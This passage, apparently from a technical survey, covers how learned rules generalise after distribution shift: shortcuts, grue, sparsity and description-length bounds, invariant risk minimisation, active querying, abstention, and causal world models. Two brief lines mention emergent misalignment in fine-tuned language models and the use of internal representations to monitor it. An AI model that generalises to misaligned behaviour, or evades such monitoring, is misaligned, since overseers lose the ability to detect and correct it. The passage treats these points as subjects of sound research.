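Their more general theorem supports the claim that the two kinds of accuracy scale separately. In it, the model is the sum of a structured part and a shortcut part. Let ε*ₖ* be the lowest error on the training distribution that the structured part can reach alone with *k* steps of reasoning, and δ*ₖ* the lowest that the shortcut part can reach alone, including a penalty for using it. Then the error on the training distribution is at most δ*ₖ*, while the error after the shift lies between *C*₁ε*ₖ* and *C*₂(ε*ₖ* + ρ*ₖ*), where *C*₁ and *C*₂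 are constants and ρ*ₖ* is an upper bound on the penalty on a good structured fit. In their numerical example, the training error is at most 0.006 for every *k*, but the error after the shift falls from at least 0.81 with one step to at most 0.056 with eight or more.

The separation comes largely from the assumptions. The theorem assumes that the structured part does about as well after the shift as before it, that the shortcut part can't make up for what the structured part misses after the shift, and that training penalises shortcuts without penalising structure too heavily. Xue and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training has such a bias, but they don't claim that the effect is universal, and they say that natural-looking shortcuts may persist through longer reasoning if nothing in training discourages them. The experiments support a narrower claim than fully separate scaling, which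 is that in two settings, accuracy after one chosen shift kept rising past the point where a developer relying on ordinary validation would have stopped.

### What testing can assure

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue from results of this kind in *You Are What You Eat* that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, because two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They argue that alignment needs a science of how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines behaviour on new inputs.

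The experiments with BERT and brackets support the first step for tests on the training distribution. HANS and the permeable wall show that tests after a shift are more informative, but each test covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. If two networks give different answers only on inputs outside the test, their scores can't reveal the difference.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that the intended rule may lose even when the data single it out. They rely on singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can be equivalent. In this theory, a solution's weight in the posterior depends on its loss and on a measure of its complexity, the *local learning coefficient*. A simpler solution with a higher loss beats a more complex one with a lower loss as long as

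*n*/ln *n* < (difference in complexity)/(difference in loss),

where *n* is the number of examples and the formula leaves out smaller terms. If the intended rule is better by 0.01 per example but its coefficient is higher by 10, the right-hand side is 1,000, and the simpler rule stays ahead until there are about 9,100 examples.

This result is about Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and others in which transformers did move from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, as predicted. In those experiments, however, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised the training tasks.

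One possible remedy is to train on broader data, since enough varied situations would include examples that conflict with most shortcuts. CoinRun is good evidence for this, because moving the coin in one level out of fifty made a large difference. BiT's much higher accuracy on distorted pictures also supports it, though BiT was also a larger network.

But the CoinRun levels were varied from the start. A program generated them with different layouts, enemies and obstacles so that agents couldn't memorise them, and this didn't help until the coin's position varied too. The training data have to include cases where the intended rule and the shortcut lead to different behaviour, so somebody has to suspect the shortcut or be lucky. The maze agents needed a lot of this kind of variety, and the BiT copies still differed after training on a huge collection of images. Fine-tuned language models complicate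 the reply further. Their pre-training data are about as broad as data get, and Soligo and colleagues found that the general misaligned solution has more influence on the pre-training distribution than the narrow one. Breadth removes some shortcuts but also makes others possible, since a model that had never read anything from the 19th century could hardly have generalised from bird names to telegraphs.

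Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that trial and error may not be enough, although it has been for most progress in machine learning. They point to steam engines, which people built by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The comparison is a reason to want theory before systems operate far outside familiar conditions, but it doesn't show that a theory of network structure is achievable. They concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be intractable.

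There is some evidence that looking inside a network can predict what tests on the training distribution miss. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues examined the attention heads of their bracket networks, the components that determine how much each symbol contributes to the answer. In some networks, a head treated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones differently from other positions. Networks with heads that did this on strings like those in training usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings, and adding this information to the training settings improved the prediction. But when the researchers disabled heads, they found that some of them worked against the nesting rule. The heads therefore helped predict whether a network followed the rule, but they were not the mechanism that carried it out. The researchers could check how reliable the prediction was only because they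 had test strings on which the rules give different answers.

There is less evidence on language models. Soligo and colleagues isolated an internal representation of general misalignment and proposed using it for monitoring, but *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence so far that emergent misalignment has stable internal signatures.

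## Assumptions under which a rule carries over to new data

Nelson Goodman posed his puzzle about "grue" in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far was green, so it was also grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for emeralds in 2031.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date, since which colour words need a date depends on one's vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue until that date and green afterwards, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030, then bleen".

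Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a similar example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel happens to be red. The rule "go by the animal, but reverse the answer if that pixel is yellow" fits these photographs as well as the intended rule does. As with the cows and camels, the training data alone cannot determine which rule to choose. Every learner therefore needs some preference among the rules that fit, and it is difficult to find a preference that there is reason to trust.

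### Few features

Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner's input comes already divided into distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels, and that the learner is biased toward rules that depend on few of them. A rule is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most *k* of the *n* features.

Suppose the intended rule *f* is *k*-sparse, and the learner returns some *k*-sparse rule *h* that fits all its training examples. Let *A* be the set of features that *f* or *h* uses, which has at most 2*k* members. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such *h* has an error of at most ε on every later distribution that gives the features in *A* the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change in any way at all. The number of training examples required is of order

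[(*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε] · log(1/(δε)),

where *d* is the VC dimension of the permitted rules on *k* given features.

By the usual bound for random samples, *h* and *f* disagree on at most a fraction ε of the training distribution. Whether they disagree on an input depends only on the features in *A*. These features have the same joint distribution in the new data, so the fraction on which they disagree is the same there.

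As in Winnow's mistake bound, irrelevant features add little to the number of examples needed, because *n* appears only inside a logarithm. With yes-or-no features and *k* = 1, the earlier formula for finite classes gives about 1,060 examples for a thousand features and about 1,750 for a million, at an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

To apply this to grue, let the features be the time *t* and *e*, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The task is to say whether the stone is green. If *k* = 1, the grue rule is not in the class because it uses both features. Once the learner has seen emeralds and sapphires at varied dates before 2030, the only rule in the class that fits is the one that uses *e*. *A* then contains only *e*, so the guarantee extends to 2031 even though no training example is from that year. Bounds based on the distance between whole distributions can't give this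 guarantee, because the training distribution and the 2031 distribution have no inputs in common.

If *k* = 2, the grue rule is in the class and fits the data, and the theorem doesn't exclude it. If a learner returns this rule, *A* includes the time, whose distribution changes, so the guarantee no longer applies. The condition therefore has to cover the features of *h* as well as those of *f*. In the photographs of cats and dogs, the features that the intended rule uses may stay the same, but a learner that reverses its answer for yellow pixels will still get every yellow-pixel image wrong.

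A second theorem requires only that no event involving the features in *A*, except very rare events, becomes more than *c* times as likely as in training. The sample must then be roughly *c* times as large.

Sparsity helps less when the shortcut uses as few features as the intended rule. Of the four rules that fit cows on grass and camels on sand, two use both shape and background, so setting *k* = 1 leaves only the shape rule and the background rule. One labelled cow on sand would then rule out the background rule. Without such a picture, the learner may return the background rule, in which case *A* contains both features. Their joint distribution changes when cows appear on sand and camels on grass, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

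Someone who compared the features one at a time would miss this change. If half the animals are cows before and after the move, then half the backgrounds are grass both times, and only the pairing of animal with background differs.

Aaronson and colleagues trained models on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns of data each model used. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two income groups.

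| Columns used | Held-back Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns do equally well in California, but the 102-column model does more than nine percentage points better in Texas. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. The paper presents this only as an association, because it measured each column separately and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. The table also shows that too much sparsity hurts performance. Californian data alone gave no reason to choose 102 columns over 449.

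The larger difficulty is that a preference for few features depends on who chooses the features. "Shape" is a single feature only after somebody has found a way to compute it. In raw pixels, an animal's outline involves thousands of features, while the colour of the ground may be readable from one pixel in a corner, so the preference would favour the shortcut of using ground colour. Goodman's objection also applies again if we replace *e* with a feature *g* that equals *e* before 2030 and 1 − *e* afterwards, because the grue rule then uses *g* alone, while the green rule needs both *g* and the date.

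Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary, and extend their theorem to rules that depend on only *k* weighted sums of the features. Rotating the coordinates then makes no difference, but the extended theorem no longer excludes the grue rule. Suppose *t* is measured in years, and a rule answers "green" when *t* + 1,000*e* is at least 2030 and less than 3030, and "blue" otherwise. An emerald in 2026 gives 3026, which is "green", and an emerald in 2031 gives 3031, which is "blue". For all dates between 1030 and 3030, this is exactly the grue rule, and it uses one weighted sum, just as the green rule does. A class that allows only a single threshold on the sum still excludes it, but because of the limit on thresholds rather than the limit on the number of sums.

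Training data can show how many features a learned rule uses and whether it fits, but not that the intended rule is equally sparse on inputs that never occurred. Later unlabelled data can show whether the features in *h* have shifted, but *A* also includes the features of *f*, which the learner doesn't know.

### Short descriptions

Another preference is for rules with short descriptions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, fix a language in which each rule has a length in bits, with at most 2ᵏ rules of length *k* or less. The learner returns the shortest rule that fits the data. If the intended rule is *L* bits long and there are *n* random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned rule's error on the same distribution is at most

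(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*n*.

For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this is about 0.7%.

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and agrees with it on the whole training set. If a shortcut exists, the learner above will never return the intended rule. In one of the paper's examples, the intended rule accepts strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every string of zeros and ones up to four symbols long, and only 01 and 0011 are positive. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" fits this set perfectly. In many languages it is shorter than a rule that has to count, but it rejects 000111 and every longer string that the intended rule accepts.

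Longer training strings would help here. A list of all balanced strings up to length 4 takes 6 symbols, and a list up to length 40 takes 420. The counting rule stays the same length, so it eventually becomes shorter than the list.

In the paper's other example, more data of the same kind don't help. Each input is a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with two marked points. In the positive training examples, the marked points are directly opposite each other on one ring, and in the negative ones they are on separate rings. The intended rule has to check that both points are on one ring and exactly half its length apart. The rule "accept if the points are connected" is shorter and fits the training examples however large the rings become. It fails only on graphs that training leaves out, such as a ring with the marked points close together.

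Like the earlier bounds for random samples, the error bound holds for shortcuts, so Yang and colleagues try to prevent them by limiting what the model can read. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes all its intermediate steps into one text and can read all of it. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. If the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem, the new text removes cues such as an earlier number that happened to match the answer throughout training.

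In the experiments, small transformers evaluated nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. On computations no longer than those in training, the recursive and chain-of-thought models both got at least 99.6% right. On computations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the chain-of-thought model 24.5%. Beyond five times the training length, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%, the latter about what guessing a digit would give. The proof of transfer covers subproblems from training that reappear inside a different problem, but not new subproblems, and the recursive model's accuracy fell when the subproblems themselves became longer than in training. Deciding what to hide also requires knowing what the answer depends on, which sparsity also required.

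Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, question whether simplicity arguments justify trust in a single trained model. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, even when some labels are noise, and still predict well on new data. A common explanation is that training picks the simplest rule that fits, and that Occam's razor justifies preferring simple rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a hypothesis class, meaning that the class can't fit arbitrary labels, and they find no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual rule. A class of two rules has a strong guarantee even if each rule takes a million bits to write down. The sine curves sin(α*x*) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite.

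The bound used by Yang and colleagues contains the length of one rule, but that length depends on the language used to describe it, and the bound holds for any language chosen before the data arrive. If the green rule is 5 bits long in one language and the grue rule is 25, swapping the two descriptions produces another language in which the theorem gives grue the better bound. Both versions are correct, because neither rule makes any errors on data from before 2030. The proof relies on the fact that few rules can be short, which is a property of the whole collection. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about related bounds for compressed networks, which are tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language.

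Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the preference for simplicity. One could assume that the world is simple, but they think this claim is too sweeping to explain much. One could also credit the people who collect and organise datasets, since their work may introduce simple patterns that a network can find. This second idea is less reassuring about shortcuts than it seems, because people's habits in taking and selecting photographs also explain why the cows appear on grass. A more modest approach is to justify a particular bias for a particular domain, as Batterman and Woodward have tried to do using the statistical structure of natural images. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this something of a retreat from a general principle, though it may be the most useful option for someone assessing a particular classifier.

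The paper assumes throughout that new data come from the training distribution, so even a complete justification of Occam's razor in that setting would not cover a distribution shift. It is easy to compare the lengths of two rules that fit the training data when both are written in a given language, but the data can't show whether the shorter one is the intended rule.

### The same rule in every environment

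Preferences for sparsity and short descriptions select among rules that fit equally well. They don't favour shape in foggy images, where the background predicts the label better than the blurred shape does. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the example of classifying cows and camels, can select shape even when it is the less accurate feature.

Training data often come from several sources, or *environments*, such as countries, hospitals or years. Developers usually shuffle them together, as the makers of MNIST did with digits from different writers, and so lose track of which correlations varied between sources. The method of Arjovsky and colleagues keeps the environments separate and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

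The model consists of a representation, which computes features from the input, and a classifier that uses those features. The aim is to minimise the total error over the training environments while requiring that the same classifier be the best one for that representation in every environment. This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version adds a penalty for each environment. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the model's output would not reduce the loss in that environment.

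Suppose that the background matches the animal in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, while the blurred shape is right 80% of the time in both. Cows and camels are equally common. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two would favour the background, which is right 85% of the time. But under logistic loss, the best score for a feature that is right with probability *q* is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)):

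| Feature | Best score, first country | Best score, second country |
|---|---|---|
| Background | ln 4 = 1.39 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| Shape | ln 4 = 1.39 | ln 4 = 1.39 |

No single score for the background is best in both countries, so a model incurs a penalty if it relies on the background but not if it relies on shape.

If the loss counted only wrong labels, "cow if the background is green" would meet the condition, because it would be the best background rule in both countries. The background must also match the animal more often in one country than in the other. Otherwise it would be as invariant as shape.

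Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments invariant risk minimization needs. In their model, core features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while the averages and noise of the spurious features change between environments. The learner sees a mixture of these features and has unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture is linear, the method recovers the best rule on the core features when there are more environments than spurious features. If there are no more environments than spurious features, its solution relies on spurious features. In that case, a rule that uses only spurious features can even have a lower training error than the best rule on the core features.

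For example, suppose two spurious features, the colours of the ground and of the vegetation, have the average readings below for cows. The averages for camels have the opposite signs, and each reading has independent noise with variance 1.

| Environment | Ground | Vegetation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After the herds trade places | −1 | −2 | −3 |

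Across the first two environments, each colour's relation to the label changes, but the relation between their sum and the label stays the same. With only those two environments, the sum therefore passes the test for invariance. It misclassifies about 1.7% of the training pictures, but about 98.3% once the herds trade places. When the third environment is included, the sum fails the test, and no other weighted sum of the two colours has the same non-zero average in all three.

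Photographs have far more than two spurious features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect spurious features to far outnumber the available environments in realistic problems. Collecting more pictures from the same environments would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data from each.

For non-linear mixtures, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that some model nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant rule on the training distribution, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in any environment that differs enough from the training ones. If the spurious correlations reverse in such an environment, the model's accuracy is close to zero. A low value of the objective therefore doesn't distinguish this model from a good one, though the proof doesn't show that training would find it. Similar results hold for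 several later variants of the method.

Invariance can be partly tested, unlike the preferences for few features and short descriptions. Anyone who has kept the data from each environment separate can measure whether a feature's relation to the label changes between environments. They still have to assume that the relation stays the same in environments nobody has sampled.

### A shared feature and a few new labels

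Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the idea of invariance to a single training distribution, the source, and a single later one, the target. The learner has a family of candidate *feature maps*, each of which reduces an input to some features. It assumes that at least one map in the family meets three conditions, which take different data to test:

| Condition | Data that can test it |
|---|---|
| The features lose no accuracy on the source and leave a gap between the classes | Labelled source |
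| Every target input lands close to some source input | Source and unlabelled target |
| Source and target inputs that land close together have the same best label | Labelled source and target |

A map that meets all three conditions is hard to find, but a learner that has one needs no target labels. It can classify a new input by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the source sample, measuring distance on the features, and its error approaches the lowest possible as that sample grows.

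Suppose the family contains two maps, one that keeps shape and one that keeps background. If the source includes enough clear-weather pictures in which shape and background conflict, the background map loses accuracy there, and labelled source data are enough to reject it. If the source has no such pictures, both maps work on it. Unlabelled target pictures then rule out the background map if the target animals stand on snow, because snow is unlike any background in training. If the target instead consists of cows on sand and camels on grass, every shape and background is familiar, so unlabelled pictures can't rule out either map. The learner then needs labels from the target, although in this case one would be enough.

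Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these limits are general. If some map passes every test that the available data allow but fails a remaining condition, for any learner there is a problem on which it fails, however much data of the same kind it receives. If the learner has unlabelled target data, that problem differs from the original only in the target's labels. If it has only source data, the source may also have to change, but by an arbitrarily small amount.

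When target labels are necessary, the learner can use them only to choose the map. It builds a nearest-neighbour classifier from source data for each candidate, and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the labelled target examples. With enough source data, the number of target labels that suffices for an error within ε of the lowest possible is of order

[∂ log(*n* + ∂) + log(1/δ)]/ε²,

where *n* is the number of source examples. The *distance dimension* ∂ measures how flexible the family is. It is the VC dimension of the rules that take four inputs and answer whether the first two are at least as far apart as the last two, according to one of the maps. For maps that keep *K* of *D* features, ∂ is at most *K* log *D*, or about 10 for one feature in a thousand. For general linear maps the bound is *D*², which is a million for a thousand features, so the saving depends heavily on how much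 the designer already knows about the right kind of map.

The assumption can also mislead a learner that has no target labels. Suppose the later animals belong to unfamiliar breeds but stand on familiar grass and sand. The test on unlabelled pictures then rejects the shape map, because the new shapes are far from any in training, and keeps the background map. If some of these cows stand on sand, no map in the family meets all three conditions. The learner could detect this from a few labelled pictures of cows on sand, but not from the source data or the unlabelled pictures.

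## Querying, abstaining and training under many shifts

In most of the cases so far, a few labelled pictures of cows on sand would have exposed the shortcut, but somebody had to know that those pictures mattered. An *active learner* finds them itself. It searches a supply of unlabelled inputs for one on which the rules in its version space disagree, then requests its label from a person.

### Asking where the rules disagree

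The four rules that fit cows on grass and camels on sand agree on both kinds of picture, so the learner doesn't query those. It can query the label of a cow on sand, which leaves two rules, and then the label of a camel on grass, which leaves one.

If every question splits the version space in half, the learner needs about log₂|*H*| questions. The halving algorithm's mistake bound is the same, but an active learner can ask its questions before deployment instead of making mistakes at unknown times. For the 1,024 threshold rules, ten questions identify the target exactly. The bound for finite classes requires about 990 random labelled examples to guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

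Active learning also helps when the threshold can be any real number. About 300 random labelled readings gave the same guarantee in that case. An active learner can collect the 300 readings without labels, sort them, and use binary search to find where they change from camels to cows, which takes nine labels.

This can work even if nobody suspects the background, but the available pictures must include some in which shape and background conflict. A learner that can generate its own pictures avoids this limit only if people can tell what they show.

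As with mistake bounds, the intended rule must be in the class. For example, the designers might want the label "cow" only when shape and background both match a cow, a rule no weighted vote can express. If a learner of weighted votes sees a cow on grass labeled "cow" and a cow on sand labeled "camel", only the background rule fits both labels. With no disagreement left among the candidate rules, the learner stops querying, and it will mislabel a camel on grass as a cow.

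### A class that questions cannot split

For some classes, asking questions is almost useless. Suppose a class contains a base rule over a million possible inputs and, for each input, a variant that gives the opposite answer there and agrees with the base rule everywhere else. If the base rule is right, each answer rules out only one variant, so it takes a million questions to be certain, even though log₂|*H*| is only about 20.

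Any class that includes arbitrary exceptions has this problem, including the class of all programs in Solomonoff induction. The learner could give the base rule more weight because its description is shorter, but then it relies on a preference for simplicity instead of on the answers. If all inputs are equally likely, overlooking one exception results in an error rate of only one in a million, but that exception could be a very important decision.

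The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that no other rule in the class fits. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest such number over all its rules. A teacher who knows the target rule can't single it out with fewer examples, and neither can an active learner, because the labels it receives must also exclude every other rule.

| Class | Target | Examples from a teacher | Questions, at worst |
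|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes on shape and background | Shape | 2 | 2 |
| All 16 rules on shape and background | Any | 4 | 4 |
| 1,024 thresholds | Any but the two end ones | 2 | 10 |
| Base rule and a million variants | Base rule | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Base rule and a million variants | One variant | 1 | 1,000,000 |

To teach a threshold, the teacher shows the readings just below and just above it, which the learner would otherwise have to search for. To teach a variant, the teacher shows the exception.

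These numbers are for a learner that treats all rules that fit the data alike. A learner that preferred low-degree rules could pick out the shape rule from all sixteen rules after seeing three kinds of picture.

### Models trained to disagree

With a large network, we have no list of surviving rules to compare. One substitute is to train two models that both fit the labelled data, with an extra loss term that rewards different answers on new, unlabelled pictures. If each model is a weighted vote between shape and background, the two can disagree on pictures of cows on sand or camels on grass only if one gives more weight to shape and the other to background. Labelling one of those pictures is then enough to choose between them.

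Flexible networks can disagree over something meaningless. A network that can fit any labels can differ from its partner on any new picture, for instance by reversing its answers whenever a corner pixel is bright. Both models may be wrong, and a label only helps us choose the better one. The method works to the extent that training tends to produce models whose disagreements involve features people care about, so it depends on implicit bias just as ordinary training does.

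### Refusing to answer

The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation concern learners that have to answer every new input. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for a learner that may decline to answer. It receives *n* labelled examples from a training distribution and *n* unlabelled ones from an arbitrary new distribution. It returns a rule *h* and a set of inputs on which to use *h*, and rejects all others. The target must be in a class of VC dimension *d* and stay the same after the shift.

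Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for disagreement in rounds.

1. It trains *h* on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another rule *c* in the class that agrees with *h* on all the training examples but differs from *h* on as many of the accepted new examples as possible.
3. If they differ on more than a share ε of the new examples, it rejects every input on which *c* and *h* differ, and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

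Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, *h* is wrong on at most a share ε of the accepted new examples. The target agrees with *h* on all the training examples, so if *h* were wrong on more than that share, the target could serve as *c* and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, and a statistical argument shows that it rarely rejects fresh examples from the training distribution.

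With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that a new input is both accepted and misclassified is at most 2ε, and the chance of rejecting an input from the training distribution is at most ε, where

ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*.

For a VC dimension of 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, ε is about 3.4%. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many to halve the error in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate for all classes.

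The theorem can't set a general limit on how many new inputs the learner rejects, because sometimes the learner should reject them all. But the share of new inputs rejected is at most the share rejected in training plus the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and new distributions give to any event. This limit is useless when the distributions don't overlap.

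Suppose shape and background never conflict in the training pictures but conflict in half the new ones, and the class consists of weighted votes. If *h* follows the background, Rejectron finds the shape rule as *c* and rejects every conflicting picture. If *h* follows shape, Rejectron finds the background rule as *c* and rejects the same pictures, although *h* would have been right on them. In both cases, it answers half the new pictures and makes no errors. The guarantee limits the damage a shortcut can do, but it doesn't establish whether the model has learned one.

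A richer class leads to more rejections. If the class can fit any labels on the training and new examples together, some *c* agrees with *h* on every training example and disagrees with it on every new one, so Rejectron rejects all the new examples. The formula also gives no useful guarantee when *d* is as large as *n*.

The paper uses a simple example to show why the learner needs unlabelled examples. The correct rule is positive on one unknown interval of a line and negative elsewhere. If every training point is negative, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring points. A learner that rejects each gap containing more than *k* new examples, and answers "negative" elsewhere, makes at most *k* errors, since the whole interval lies in one gap. A learner that chose its rejections before seeing the new examples couldn't guarantee this without rejecting every gap.

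For the same reason, the method withstands an adversary who inspects *h*, finds one misclassified input and submits it thousands of times. The repetition itself produces a large disagreement. A related algorithm, which needs no training labels, looks for any two rules that agree on the training data and differ on the new data, so it may reject more than necessary. In small tests on handwritten letters, a simplified version achieved high accuracy, and the inputs it rejected were mostly adversarial examples in one test and capital letters absent from training in another.

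Noise makes the guarantee much worse. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both the training and test distributions, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. If η is 1%, that is on the order of 10%. The proof that the algorithm is efficient also assumes a procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled set. Gradient descent on a network is not guaranteed to do this, and if it fails to find a rule that differs from *h*, the algorithm may accept inputs that *h* gets wrong.

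Rejections also disadvantage the people they affect. If a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people declines to answer for dark-skinned ones, it makes fewer errors but is still unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more diverse data in such cases, or not using machine learning at all.

A developer can use the rejection rate to test a new source of pictures. Suppose ε is 3.4% and the developer refuses to deploy if the algorithm rejects more than 5% of the new pictures. If the source passes, using *h* on every picture gives an error of at most 6.8% + 5%, or about 12%. When nothing has changed, the algorithm rejects at most 3.4% of pictures, so the source normally passes. Theorists study guarantees of this form as *testable learning with distribution shift*. Passing the test is evidence about this source only.

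### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

An online learner can ask for the label whenever the rules that fit the labels so far disagree, and predict only when they all agree. If the target rule is in the class and someone answers every query correctly, the learner never makes a mistake, whatever inputs arrive.

The number of questions can be very large. For the 1,024 thresholds, an adversary can present the readings 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each answer of "camel" removes only one rule, so the learner asks 1,023 questions. Allowing a single mistake reduces this to at most 61. The learner asks only when at least 32 of the remaining rules predict each answer, which can happen at most 31 times, and otherwise follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, at most 31 rules remain, and the learner needs at most 30 more questions to find the right one. With ten mistakes allowed, halving needs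 no questions. Goldwasser and colleagues mention earlier work on trading mistakes for refusals, and note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn when inputs arrive in an arbitrary sequence.

The learner asks far fewer questions when inputs are random. Suppose thresholds and readings can be any real number and the readings are independent draws from one distribution. The learner has to ask about the *m*th reading only if that reading is closer to the threshold than every earlier reading on its side. This happens with probability at most 2/*m*, so the learner asks at most about 29 questions on average over a million readings. If the distribution then changes, the same argument applies to the new readings, so the learner asks at most about 29 more on average over the next million and still makes no mistakes. Few other guarantees hold after a shift without any assumption about what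 the shift is. This one requires a class of rules in which a few answers determine the labels of most inputs, so it does not extend to a base rule with arbitrary exceptions.

Avoiding mistakes altogether matters most when they are irreversible. Most learning algorithms with guarantees explore by trial and error, which assumes that the learner can recover from anything it tries. Theorists have proved that, under suitable assumptions, an agent that instead asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations can approach the mentor's performance while asking about a share of its decisions that falls towards zero. Under stronger assumptions, similar results hold for an agent that has no mentor but has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Doing nothing is a less reasonable fallback for a car on a motorway than for a program that sorts photographs.

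All of this requires the agent to recognise that it needs help. In the CoinRun and maze games, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs missed the change in the goal's position. A level with a displaced coin contains the same walls, monsters and coin as before, so only someone who knows that the coin is the goal would find it unfamiliar. A simpler rule, asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it, did better.

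### What success under many shifts implies

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead assume that an agent already does well after many shifts and prove what it must have learned.

Their model of the environment is a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It determines how the variables are distributed, both in ordinary conditions and after an *intervention*, in which someone changes a variable from outside. A *local* intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to one value or moving an object a metre to the left. A mixture of interventions applies one of several, chosen at random.

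An agent's regret here is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best policy in the same environment. The theorem is that, in almost all environments, policies with no regret after every mixture of local interventions determine the diagram and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If regret is always at most δ, the policies determine an approximation that may omit weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

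The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, while steering a robot doesn't.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise one fixed policy would do everywhere.
- The agent does well after interventions on all the relevant variables, including those it can't observe, and it knows which intervention has taken place.
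- Whoever recovers the model knows the utility function.

Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, so an agent that has to cope without being told must also have learned whatever the task requires of an agent that is told.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The recovery works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a farmer must decide whether to leave a herd in a meadow overnight or bring it in. Compared with bringing it in, leaving it out is worth +1 if the meadow stays dry and −3 if it floods. An observer wants to know *p*, the probability of a flood when the river is high.

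1. Tell the farmer that someone will raise the river with probability *q*, and otherwise keep the meadow dry.
2. The expected advantage of leaving the herd out is then *q*(1 − 4*p*) + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 4*pq*.
3. An optimal farmer therefore leaves the herd out while *q* is below 1/(4*p*) and brings it in above that value.
4. If the farmer switches at *q* = 0.417, *p* must be 0.6.

In the same way, mixing a low river with a certain flood gives the probability of a flood when the river is low. If that probability is 0.1, the river's level must influence flooding. The observer can then ask what influences the river. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes this as an induction that starts with the causes of the utility, moves to their causes, and continues until it has covered everything upstream.

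If the farmer's decisions may fall short of the best by up to 0.1, the switch could happen anywhere between 0.375 and 0.458, so the observer learns only that *p* is between about 0.55 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, and measured how the procedure's accuracy depended on the agents' regret.

The theorem shows that the agent carries enough information to determine the model, but it doesn't establish that the agent has a diagram inside it. A huge table listing the best decision for every mixture of interventions would also determine the model. Building an agent this way would be wildly impractical, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

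### Why one distribution is not enough

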